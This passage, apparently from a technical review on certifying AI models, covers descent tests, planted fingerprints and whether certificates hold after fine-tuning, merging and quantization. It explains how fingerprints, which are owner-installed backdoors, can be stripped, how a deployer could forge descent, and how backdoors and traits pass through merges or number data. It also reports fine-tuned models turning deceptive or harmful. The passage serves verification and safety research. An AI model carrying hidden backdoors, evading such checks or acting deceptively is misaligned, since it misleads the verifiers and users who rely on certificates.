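The test that needs less compute relies on the fact that models occasionally repeat short phrases from their training data, more often from recent data. The tester counts how many sequences of up to eight tokens the text shares with each batch of training data, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. For an unmodified Pythia 6.9B checkpoint, 1.28 million tokens of text gave a median p-value of 0.025, and 19.2 million tokens gave 0.0003. After the model had trained for 10,000 more steps, 19.2 million tokens gave only 0.044. Because the test needs so much text, it may suit a study of a whole platform but not of a single account.

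The other test needs far less text and much more computing. The developer returns to a checkpoint from near the end of the run and repeats the last part several times, with the same data in new random orders. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the reshuffled copies. With $\chi(\mu_0)$ for the text's average log-probability under the original, and $m$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation across the copies, the statistic is

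$$z = \frac{\chi(\mu_0)-m}{s}.$$

On a toy model of 3 million weights trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training allowed detection from 320 tokens, with approximate p-values below 0.001. For a larger test, Kuditipudi and colleagues used existing versions of OLMo 2 7B that differed only in the order of the last 50 billion tokens, about 1% of pre-training. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials had p-values of 0.06 or more.

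This is the finest distinction that any test based on answers has drawn, since the copies share 99% of their training. But on the toy model, the test stopped working once a deployer had fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original run used. Repeating 1% of a $100 million run would cost about $1 million per copy.

### What each test requires

| Test | From the developer | From the suspect | What a match shows |
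|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to the same prompts; the tester adds control models | Next tokens for 500 to 3,000 prompts | Closer to this model than to any control |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers from every candidate ancestor | Next tokens for the same prompts | Closer than the remaining candidates |
| Zhang and colleagues, Stemma | Token probabilities on multiple-choice questions | Its chosen options | The same unusual mistakes |
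| Kuditipudi and colleagues, with probabilities | Ordered training data, ideally a reference model | Probabilities of 100,000 to 5 million excerpts | Dependence on this data order |
| The same, from sampled tokens | The same | One or more next tokens for each of 3 million excerpts | Dependence on this data order |
| The same, from shared phrases | A searchable index of the ordered data | More than a million tokens of its text | Dependence on this data order |
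| The same, from reshuffled copies | Ordered data, a late checkpoint and computing power | A few hundred tokens of its text | Dependence on the order of the last part of the run |

The agreement tests suit a first search because they take little computation and need no cooperation if the suspected parent is public. The palimpsest test gives stronger evidence for a certificate, but only someone with the ordered training data can run it. A verifier who has checked a training transcript already has the data. Other verifiers must get it from the developer, who may withhold it for fear of copyright claims or to protect trade secrets. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

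They also wanted to avoid altering the model, as planting secret queries in it would, so their test needs many requests. At the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, they estimated that testing 8 million excerpts of eight tokens each would cost about $179. It would also take 56 million separate requests, which a provider would almost certainly notice.

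## Do planted fingerprints survive later changes to a model?

The palimpsest test doesn't alter the model, but it needs millions of requests. A developer who is willing to alter the model needs only about ten. Before release, the developer picks some secret queries and trains the model to give each one an answer that no other model would give. Later, the developer sends the queries to a suspect service and checks for those answers. Researchers borrowed this technique from backdoor attacks, and a planted fingerprint is itself a backdoor installed by the model's owner.

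*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* lists five criteria for a planted fingerprint. The owner must be able to read it, it must leave the model's abilities intact, it must survive later changes to the model, outsiders must find it hard to detect, and unrelated models must not show it. Most of the disagreement between papers is about whether fingerprints survive later changes.

### Measuring success

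The usual score is the fingerprint success rate (FSR). If the developer has $n$ secret queries $x_i$ with planted answers $y_i$, and $M$ is the suspect model, then

$$\text{FSR} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{M(x_i)=y_i\}.$$

In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) send each query ten times with ordinary random sampling and count a match if the reply begins with the planted answer. Looser checks, which accept the answer anywhere in the reply or just a keyword from the answer, miss fewer descendants, but unrelated models pass them more easily.

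A verifier doesn't need every planted answer to survive. Suppose an unmarked model gives a planted answer 3% of the time, a false-alarm rate that *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites from earlier work on one scheme. If the replies are independent, the chance of four or more matches in ten queries is about 1 in 7,000, so a fingerprint whose success rate has fallen to 40% can still identify a model. If the rate falls to 0%, the verifier can't tell a descendant that lost its fingerprint from a model that never had one.

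### The main designs

**Instructional Fingerprinting**, published by Jiashu Xu and colleagues in 2024, is the scheme most often used for comparison in later papers. Its queries are strings of rare or scrambled tokens inside an ordinary chat format, and they all have the same fixed answer. The developer mixes them with about 14 times as many normal dialogues to protect the model's other abilities. In one variant, the developer trains the model itself, and anyone who can send it queries can check for the fingerprint. In another, the developer trains only an adapter and the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token on input). The verifier then needs access to the suspect model's weights to load these parts into it.

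The strange queries are easy to spot. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, a score of how surprising a text is to a language model. It averaged 1,813 for these queries, compared with 60 and 26 for two collections of ordinary instructions.

**Chain & Hash** (Russinovich and Salem, 2024) uses ordinary questions. A cryptographic hash function assigns each question an answer word, so the developer cannot freely pick answers to suit a model that already exists.

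**FPEdit** changes the weights directly. Its pairs look like plausible facts, such as "MODEL OWNER" with the answer "MICROSOFT". In each layer, one matrix $W$ turns a list of numbers $k$, which represents the input, into a list $v$ that influences the output. Wang and colleagues compute the $k_*$ that a query produces and the $v_*$ that would lead to the planted answer. They then look for the change $\Delta$ to the matrix that minimizes

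$$\|(W+\Delta)k_*-v_*\|^2+\|\Delta\|^2+\|\Delta K_p\|^2.$$

The first term links the query to its answer, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the pairs planted earlier, whose inputs are in $K_p$. The method also restricts $\Delta$ to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. A formula gives the solution, so editing ten pairs into Llama 2 7B takes under two minutes on one processor. Planting the same natural pairs by ordinary fine-tuning had a success rate of 72.8%, compared with 100% for editing.

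*KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed answers with private knowledge. It generates more than 300 short narratives about six invented people in two families and trains models on them. To check a suspect model, it supplies the first half of each narrative and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real second half. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) uses a similar idea with 100 ordinary news texts. It tests whether the suspect model assigns these texts unusually high probability compared with slightly reworded versions, so it needs token probabilities as well as answers.

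*DNF* plants fingerprints that depend on both the style of a query and a hidden detail in it. For example, the query may be computer code in which one variable has a particular kind of name. Only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts triggered the planted answer.

**SimPrint** (Hong, Peng and colleagues, *From Bits to Beliefs*, September 2026) spreads the evidence over many questions. It starts with an eight-character owner name and adds 16 check characters using a Reed–Solomon code, a standard method for repairing damaged data. The resulting 24 characters make 192 bits. Each bit becomes a natural question with two acceptable answers, and a secret key determines which answer means 0 and which means 1. The unedited model already gives the required answer to about half of the questions, and a single edit to one layer changes its answers to the rest.

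The verifier asks all 192 questions and treats unclear replies as missing. If $e$ characters are wrong and $r$ are missing, the code recovers the name as long as

$$2e+r\le 16.$$

The code can therefore repair eight wrong characters. One wrong answer spoils a whole character, so if wrong answers occur at random, the code works only when no more than about 5% of answers are wrong. An unmarked model gets about half of the answers wrong, so it fails. Hong and colleagues also require the owner to register a hash of the name and the key before release, because anyone who could choose the key afterwards could make any model's answers decode to any name.

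### What survives

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the models and settings in each comparison. Wang and colleagues' figures for quantization and pruning are instead averages over four models. The first number in a merging proportion is the marked model's share, so 2:8 means the marked model makes up 20% of the merged model. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Fingerprint | Tested in | Fine-tuning | Merging | 4-bit copy | Pruning |
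|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Wang and colleagues | 33–100% | 9:1: 60%; 7:3: 25% | 90% | 91% |
| Same | *EverTracer* | 0–100% | 5:5: 88–100%; 2:8: 0–100% | – | 0% |
| Same | *KinGuard* | 0–88% | – | – | – |
| Same | *DNF* | 100% | – | – | – |
| Same | Hong and colleagues | 0–80% | 5:5 and 2:8: 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | *EverTracer* | 0% | 5:5: 0% | – | 30–70% |
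| FPEdit | Wang and colleagues | 94–100% | 9:1: 100%; 7:3: 58% | 99.5% | 90% |
| EverTracer | *EverTracer* | 15–98% | 5:5: 79–100%; 2:8: 51–99% | – | 13–72% |
| KinGuard | *KinGuard* | 62–100% | Near 100% | – | – |
| DNF | *DNF* | 34–98% | 5:5: 87–100%; 2:8: 0–100% | – | – |
| SimPrint | Hong and colleagues | 100% | 5:5 and 2:8: 100% | 100% | 100% |

The KinGuard row uses a different scale. Its "success rate" is an AUC for telling private narratives from control texts, so 50% is chance. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions, the marked Llama 2 scored 62%, hardly better than the 55% of an unmarked Llama 2. EverTracer also has its own measure, the share of planted texts recognized when the test is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of other texts.

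Whether a fingerprint survives merging depends heavily on the method. Task arithmetic adds up each model's changes to a shared base in the stated proportions, so a mark with a 20% share keeps a fifth of its strength. TIES keeps only each model's largest changes and averages those that point the same way, so a strong mark can be diluted much less. *EverTracer* reports that Instructional Fingerprinting at 2:8 had a survival rate of 0% under task arithmetic and 62.5% under TIES. *DNF* reports 0% and 100%, respectively, for its own marks on a Falcon model. Hong and colleagues' merging results cover only TIES and a variant of it, so SimPrint's 100% at 2:8 may not carry over to a plain average.

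The percentages also rest on few queries. Instructional Fingerprinting's results in *EverTracer* mostly change in steps of 12.5 points, which suggests eight queries per model. If so, a drop from 100% to 75% means that only two answers changed.

### Why the figures disagree

*KinGuard* calls Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable, reporting that its survival rate after fine-tuning was 0% on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and 12.5 to 87.5% on Qwen2.5. *DNF* reports that all of the method's planted answers survived. The papers share a first author, Zhenhua Xu of Zhejiang University, and both test the variant of the method that a verifier can check through queries alone.

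The main difference is the base model, since *DNF* measured its 100% on Mistral 7B. *EverTracer*, which Zhenhua Xu also led, tested Mistral and Llama in a single setup, and the mark's survival rate was 75 to 100% on Mistral and 0% on both Llama models. The amount of fine-tuning cannot be the main cause, although *DNF* used only 5,000 examples per dataset and *KinGuard* used 6,000 to 52,000. In *EverTracer*, the mark on Mistral was intact after 52,000 examples, while the one on Llama 2 disappeared after 6,000.

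The two papers that report zeros for Llama, *KinGuard* and *EverTracer*, also provide less confirmation than they seem to. Their scores for the competing methods on Llama 2 and Llama 3 are identical, even in a test that deletes random characters from the queries, so these scores probably come from one set of experiments.

The conflict with Wang and colleagues' results is harder to explain. They found that all the planted answers survived on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and 33 to 86% survived on Llama 2. Hong and colleagues found that 70 to 80% survived on Llama 3 8B. All of these teams fine-tuned on versions of the same three datasets (Alpaca, ShareGPT and Dolly). Wang and colleagues made three passes through the data, more than the *EverTracer* team, so the amount of training does not explain their higher survival rates.

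A more likely cause is how each team planted the mark. An appendix to *EverTracer* notes that the near-perfect figures in the original 2024 paper belong to the variant that requires access to the weights, and that the query-only variant reached about 40%. The *EverTracer* team also planted the mark by training an adapter instead of the whole model, and suggests that this might fix the answers less firmly in the model.

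Pruning results have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report 91% survival after pruning 20% of the weights, while *EverTracer* reports 0% on Llama 2 after pruning 5 to 20%. The *EverTracer* team used a tool that removes whole structures. Removing 20% with this tool, using the same size criterion as Wang and colleagues, raised Llama 2's perplexity from 48 to 655, so the model was badly damaged. Wang and colleagues probably used a milder form of pruning under the same name.

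Every figure in the table comes from researchers who were proposing their own fingerprint and who set up the rival schemes themselves. That setup can fail. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, iSeal, which requires a secret from the original trainer, succeeded only 10% of the time on Llama 3 8B before any later changes to the model. Its scores of 0 to 10% after those changes therefore mostly reflect a failed planting. Results that go against a paper's own interest deserve more trust, such as the finding in *DNF* that the older scheme outlasted the new one. Chain & Hash also did consistently badly across models after fine-tuning, scoring 0% in nearly every test and never above 10%, but all of those tests come from Zhenhua Xu's papers.

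### Hosts who try to remove the mark

Fine-tuning, merging and compression are usually done for other reasons, but a host who suspects a fingerprint can also try to suppress it directly. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against such a host. They assumed that the host has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret queries. They also assumed that the host has no other model of equal quality, since otherwise there would be little reason to misuse this one.

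The share of secret queries that no longer verified was 100% for eight of the ten schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and FPEdit. It was 94% for EditMF, another scheme based on editing, and 65% for one that plants a statistical pattern in the model's replies on certain subjects. The paper's abstract claims a complete bypass of all ten, which overstates the last two results.

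Nasery and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness by comparing accuracy with the base model's on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia. They describe the loss as minimal. Their evaluation is closer to independent than the comparisons above, because only one of the ten schemes, Perinucleus, comes from Nasery's own earlier research.

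They trace the failures to four general weaknesses.

- Seven schemes rely on verbatim checks, so a small alteration to the reply can hide the planted answer. This was the only weakness they listed for FPEdit, and it was enough.
- Five make the model far more confident in the planted answer than in ordinary text, which makes the answer stand out even to a host who doesn't know the query.
- Four use queries that no ordinary user would write.
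- Some leave statistical patterns that leak into everyday replies, where a host can learn them.

Looser checks helped against the simplest attack and forced the host to give up more of the model's usefulness. Nasery and colleagues then combined two weaknesses to recover that usefulness and still evade verification. FPEdit uses natural-sounding queries (average perplexity 43), which protect it from a filter on incoming questions but not from changes to the outgoing replies.

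SimPrint, which appeared about a year later, avoids some of these weaknesses because its questions are natural and no single reply matters much. It scored 100% when Hong and colleagues changed the system prompt, reworded the questions or perturbed them. A host who knows the scheme and adapts to it would be a harder test.

For certificates, this kind of removal matters mainly when a deployer wants to hide which model theirs was derived from. In that case, a missing fingerprint would be poor evidence that the two models are unrelated.

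### When to plant the mark

All of the planting methods above start from a finished model and change its weights. If a verifier has already certified that model, the developer's fingerprint is itself an uncertified change, and the file no longer matches the certified hash.

The developer can avoid this by planting the mark during the certified run. Narratives like KinGuard's work well for this because the model learns them through ordinary language-model training. The developer can add them to the dataset before computing the seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol, and the transcript then covers them like any other document. The verifier will see the secret texts and must keep them confidential. The texts should probably go near the end of the run, since the models in the *Hubble* study remembered later passages better than earlier ones. The survival figures above are weak evidence about marks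 planted early in pre-training, because even the heaviest fine-tuning tested, by Wang and colleagues, used at most 156,000 examples, while a large pre-training run covers trillions of tokens.

A developer can also plant the fingerprint as the last step before certification. If they do this by fine-tuning, Liu and Sharma's log can record the steps like any other training. An edit like FPEdit's is not a training step, so it would fail a replay check and needs its own record. FPEdit changes one matrix in each of five layers of Llama 2 7B, so hashing each matrix separately would confirm that the rest of the model is unchanged.

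That check doesn't show what else the developer put into the five matrices. FPEdit shows that an edit this small can hide ten responses with little effect on 20 benchmarks. A certificate of no hidden behaviour would have to list the planted queries as exceptions, at least in a sealed annex. Any safety tests should use the marked weights.

Marking each customer's copy individually makes this harder. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that reads a description of a query and its answer, such as a customer's ID, and produces a small adapter in one step. The method is meant for providers who need hundreds or thousands of marked copies of one model. Once the provider merges the adapters into the model, each customer's file has a different hash and none matches the certificate, so each copy needs its own signed record. The provider could instead ship the adapter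 separately from the certified file, but then a customer could leave it out.

### Durable marks and unnoticed changes

A mark that survives every change cannot show that the model is unchanged. SimPrint recovers the owner's name equally well from an untouched copy and from a merge in which the marked model had a 20% share. FPEdit's answers would probably also survive fine-tuning on texts that the certificate ruled out. As with any descent test, the verifier needs other evidence about later changes.

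A fragile fingerprint could reveal that a model has been changed. Chain & Hash answers almost always disappear after fine-tuning, so their absence from a service that claims to run the certified weights would be a reason to investigate. Their presence would be weaker evidence that the weights are unchanged, because the fine-tuning in those tests used thousands of examples. A deployer could make a small edit like FPEdit's, which is designed to leave the model's other answers alone, and the fragile fingerprint would probably survive.

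## Does a certificate still hold for a model derived from the certified one?

A surviving fingerprint is evidence of where a model came from, but a certificate may no longer apply to a model even if it descends from the certified one. In the earlier example of five companies, a verifier certified that the developer had used only the declared dataset to produce the final weights. The table shows what each kind of test would report for the five deployments, and its last column shows whether the certified claim is still true of the model in use.

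| Deployment | Hash check | Descent test on the weights | Planted fingerprint | Trained only on the declared data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Match | Related | Present | Yes |
| 4-bit copy | No match | Related | Usually present | Yes |
| Light fine-tune | No match | Related | Present with durable schemes, often gone with older ones | No |
| Merge | No match | Related in part | Depends on the share and the merging method | No |
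| Unrelated model | No match | Unrelated | Absent, unless the deployer plants it | Unknown |

None of the three tests matches the last column in every row. The hash check rejects the 4-bit copy, although simple rounding adds no training data and the claim is still true. The other two tests accept the fine-tuned model, although the company trained it on its own customer-service dialogues.

### What a looser test gives up

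Let $A$ be the set of models that a test accepts. Passing the test guarantees a property $P$ only if every model in $A$ has that property, so the guaranteed properties are

$$G(A)=\{P : P(M)\ \text{is true for every}\ M\in A\}.$$

If a looser test accepts a larger set $A'$ that contains $A$, it can't guarantee anything that the stricter test doesn't, so $G(A') \subseteq G(A)$. A hash check accepts only one file, so everything the verifier established about that file still holds, including its safety test results. By contrast, the weight tests of Zhu and colleagues still matched Llemma to its base model after 750 billion further tokens of training, so passing them doesn't guarantee any property that this much training could have changed.

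Claims that something happened during the certified run still hold for the training history of every derived model. If the run included a million examples of refusing dangerous requests, every descendant has been through that training, though it may have lost the effect. If the run used at least a certain amount of computation, every descendant's training history includes at least that much. Claims that something did not happen cannot be relied on after the first unchecked change, because someone could have added the forbidden texts or exceeded the limit on computation. Many of the claims a regulator would care about are negative, such as that the training data contained no texts on writing cyber exploits.

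### Small changes with broad effects

Certified safety training may also stop working after a small change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to electrocute oneself and calls to eradicate humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

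Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured it in eight open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice, by training a small adapter for one pass through the data. They then scored the models on 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift was

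$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

For example, a model that deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards has a shift of 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift, eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in refusal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −4.1 |
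| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls shifted by close to zero. A harmful fine-tune and its control descend from the same parent through equally small changes, so a descent test would almost certainly accept both, and a pass gives a verifier no reason to think that a service runs the harmless one.

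The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so damage to the model may explain some of its shift. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used language models to judge the answers. They suspect that Qwen3.8-27B barely shifted because its unusual design meant the adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. If so, the same data might have more effect under a different training method.

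Domingues and colleagues report that research from 2023 and 2024 found that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even with small amounts of harmless data. In their experiment, average refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 points and rose in three models, so a verifier who only counted refusals would have missed most of the change.

Quantization needs no training, but it can activate a harmful behaviour that an attacker has prepared in the full-precision model, as in the attacks that Sharif cites. A certificate based on tests of the 16-bit model would then mislead users of the 4-bit copy.

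Merging can bring in hidden behaviour from an uncertified parent. Planted fingerprints are hidden behaviours installed on purpose, and some survived merges in which the marked model had only a small share. A backdoor in the uncertified parent could survive in the same way. Traits that arise by accident may fade sooner, since researchers designed the fingerprints to last.

### Hidden traits and a shared starting model

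Knowing a model's parent still helps in judging its risks. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A safety problem in one fine-tune of the certified model is therefore a reason to examine others.

Shared origins matter more directly when one model generates training data for another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, fine-tuned a student on them, and found that the student often came to prefer the same animal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), they found that this happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model, and later research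 transferred backdoors the same way.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose that both models start from weights $W$ and the teacher has since moved to $W+\delta$. For small changes, their outputs on an input $x$ differ by $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ again contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its next step is $\eta J(x)^{\top}J(x)\delta$, with $\eta$ the step size. The dot product of this step with $\delta$ is

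$$\eta\,\|J(x)\delta\|^2\ge 0,$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student started elsewhere, the difference between the outputs would include everything else that separates the two models, and the calculation would no longer apply.

There were exceptions in later experiments. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment on Pythia models with 160 million weights, varying what teacher and student had in common. The study counted the runs in which the student chose the teacher's animal more often than any control student did. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of that animal among those runs.

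| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared start, but with number data a shared start makes it much stronger. In larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between a 7-billion-weight OLMo model and a Qwen model of the same size, in either direction. The students' preferences were at most 1.3 points above the untrained models', and in four of the six cases they were below.

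When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every next token instead of its numbers, all the students acquired the preference, and those that shared a model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. A company that distils an open-weight model on its own machines has access to those probabilities. A weight comparison would show no relationship between such a student and its teacher, even though the trait could have passed between them.

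Nobody has settled how common the effect is outside experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B instead of an adapter, but Tang and colleagues obtained it by training all the weights of their much smaller Pythia model.

A fine-tuning record should therefore name the parent model and any model that generated the training data. If these models share a base, inspecting the data is not enough, because the trait may be invisible in it.

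### Passing a descent test on purpose

The easiest way for a deployer to pass a descent test is to use a real descendant of the certified model. It can train the certified checkpoint further on texts that the certificate ruled out, and the result will still be a genuine descendant. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers a more deceptive deployer, which adapts an openly released image model, keeps the new weights secret, and presents the service as the unmodified original.

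A deployer needs to forge descent only if it wants to run a model that was not derived from the certified one. Exact p-values give little protection against such forgery, because they guard only against chance matches between models with independent starting weights. If the deployer copies weights from the certified model into its own, the two are no longer independent and the test correctly reports a relationship. That relationship does not prove that the deployed model descends from the certified one.

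Copying part of a model is enough. Suppose that one of 32 layers is copied and gives a p-value of $10^{-40}$, while the other 31 each give 0.5. Fisher's method adds them up to

$$-2\ln 10^{-40}-31\cdot 2\ln 0.5\approx 184+43=227,$$

compared with about 64 for unrelated models. The combined p-value is below $10^{-19}$, even though 31 layers have nothing to do with the certified run. Partial copying also happens for legitimate reasons. Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a hybrid design, probably shares its embedding layer and some of its attention matrices with Mistral 7B.

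A verifier can instead test the null hypothesis that at least one layer is unrelated, and accept descent only if the largest of the 32 p-values is below 0.01. The forged model would then pass with probability about $0.01^{31}$. But this rule also rejects some real descendants. Zhu and colleagues found no match for 3 of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B when they compared it with the model Meta had pruned it from. The rule suits a claim of light fine-tuning, where every layer should still be recognizable.

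The palimpsest test has a different weakness. A deployer that knows the order of the certified run's data can build a trace of it into another model. Suppose that it trains its own model slightly more on documents from the second half of the run, and that this raises their log-probability by a fraction $a$ of the natural spread between texts. The correlation with the training order is then about

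$$\rho\approx\frac{\sqrt{12}}{8}\,a\approx 0.43\,a.$$

A rise of 2.3% of the spread gives a correlation of 0.01, which is within the range Kuditipudi and colleagues measured for real descendants. By this estimate, a forger with the ordered data would need little extra training.

Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't depend on keeping the training details secret, which is useful in an ownership dispute because anyone can repeat the test. A certificate verifier has a reason to keep the training order confidential, at least from deployers. But secrecy doesn't help against a cheating developer, who already knows the order.

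Planted fingerprints have the same problem, since anyone who knows the secret queries can quickly plant the answers in another model.

### False claims in ownership disputes

Researchers on model ownership have studied forged evidence for longer, but mainly evidence forged by accusers. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) shows that an accuser can claim models that nobody stole. The accuser looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer, that fool many separately trained models in the same way. If the accuser presents these as its own model's fingerprint, independently trained models will match it too. Liu and Zhang argue that preventing such claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that work across models.

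*FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same kind of attack on three fingerprint tests. The forger used the fast gradient sign method, a simple technique that shifts each number in the input slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. The forger could then claim any independent model registered after its own.

This attack carries over to certificates if the developer chooses the test questions. A dishonest developer could register questions that most models answer the same way, then serve any model it liked under the certificate. The verifier should therefore choose the questions after the developer has committed to the certified weights, and try them on unrelated models before using them. Nikolić and colleagues' controls provide this check on unrelated models for ordinary prompts.

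*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) also aims to reject false claims about a model's parent. Its adversary claims that somebody else's model derives from one of the adversary's own. The adversary can read that model's weights but doesn't know how the owner trained it. It also can't alter the parent's files, including the starting weights, because the hosting platform keeps them.

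These assumptions are too optimistic for a certificate, because a dishonest deployer controls the supposed descendant, knows how it was trained and can adjust it until it passes. It would still help if the verifier, rather than the deployer, held the parent's certified checkpoint and starting weights, because nobody could then substitute a different parent that makes the test easier to pass.

### Extending the certificate to the new model

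One remedy is to certify the modification too, for example with Liu and Sharma's training log. Claims about absent data then cover both stages, as long as the verifier checks both datasets. The errors add up at worst. If the verifier would wrongly accept a false claim about the original run with probability $\epsilon_0$ and about later changes with probabilities $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_k$, the risk for the whole chain is at most

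$$\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_k.$$

With an original run and two later changes at 1% each, that is 3%.

Small modifications also take little compute to check completely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that each fine-tuning run it used to induce misalignment took 20 to 75 minutes on a single Nvidia H100- or H200-class GPU. A verifier could repeat such a run in full, which would also expose the one-step swap of weights that replaying 1% of steps usually misses. The verifier would still have to allow for hardware noise when comparing the results, and the company would have to share its data with the verifier or a trusted party.

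Knowing all of the training data isn't enough to predict how the model will behave. Domingues and colleagues list experiments in which a fine-tuned model became misaligned even though every training example, such as a statement of aesthetic preference, was innocuous on its own. The number sequences that carry hidden traits would also pass an inspection.

A verifier could therefore re-evaluate the derived model, but the result depends heavily on the questions. Researchers have usually measured emergent misalignment with a handful of open questions. Domingues and colleagues gave all 104 of their fine-tuned models the eight standard questions and compared the results with those of their longer test. The short test ranked the models' overall shifts fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. However, the models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the short test, while the longer test measured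 a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the short test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

Test conditions also matter. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual system prompt. Domingues and colleagues also cite research in which misaligned models passed standard tests after attempted repairs but were still misaligned in a certain context. If a model gives no bad answers to 3,000 independent test questions, the verifier can be 95% confident that its rate of bad answers to similar questions is below 0.1%. That bound doesn't apply to questions or system prompts that differ from the tested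 ones.

The two remedies cover different gaps, so a deployment may need both.

| Deployment | Evidence about its history | Evidence about its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Matching hash | The original tests still apply |
| 4-bit copy | Repeat the rounding and compare hashes | Test the 4-bit file |
| Light fine-tune | Log or replay the fine-tuning from the certified hash | Test the new weights |
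| Merge | Certify the other parent and repeat the averaging | Test the merged weights |
| Unrelated model | A certificate of its own | Tests of its own |

Running these checks on every change takes time and money, so a regulator may prefer to ignore changes below a certain size. However, choosing a measure of size that reflects the risk is difficult.

### The European Commission's one-third threshold

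The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

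If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is fixed at a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data requires more computation on a larger model.

A company whose modification crosses the threshold has to document only that modification, including the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models, which include evaluating the model and reducing its risks. The Commission expects that the model's original provider cannot foresee how such a large modification changes the risk. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

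The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the rule and explains that the guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a newer set of answers, which also covers modified models. It reports that the Commission's AI Office plans to rely first on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers if those fail. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of a compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The summary doesn't identify which of the several compute thresholds in the Act and its guidelines is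 under review.

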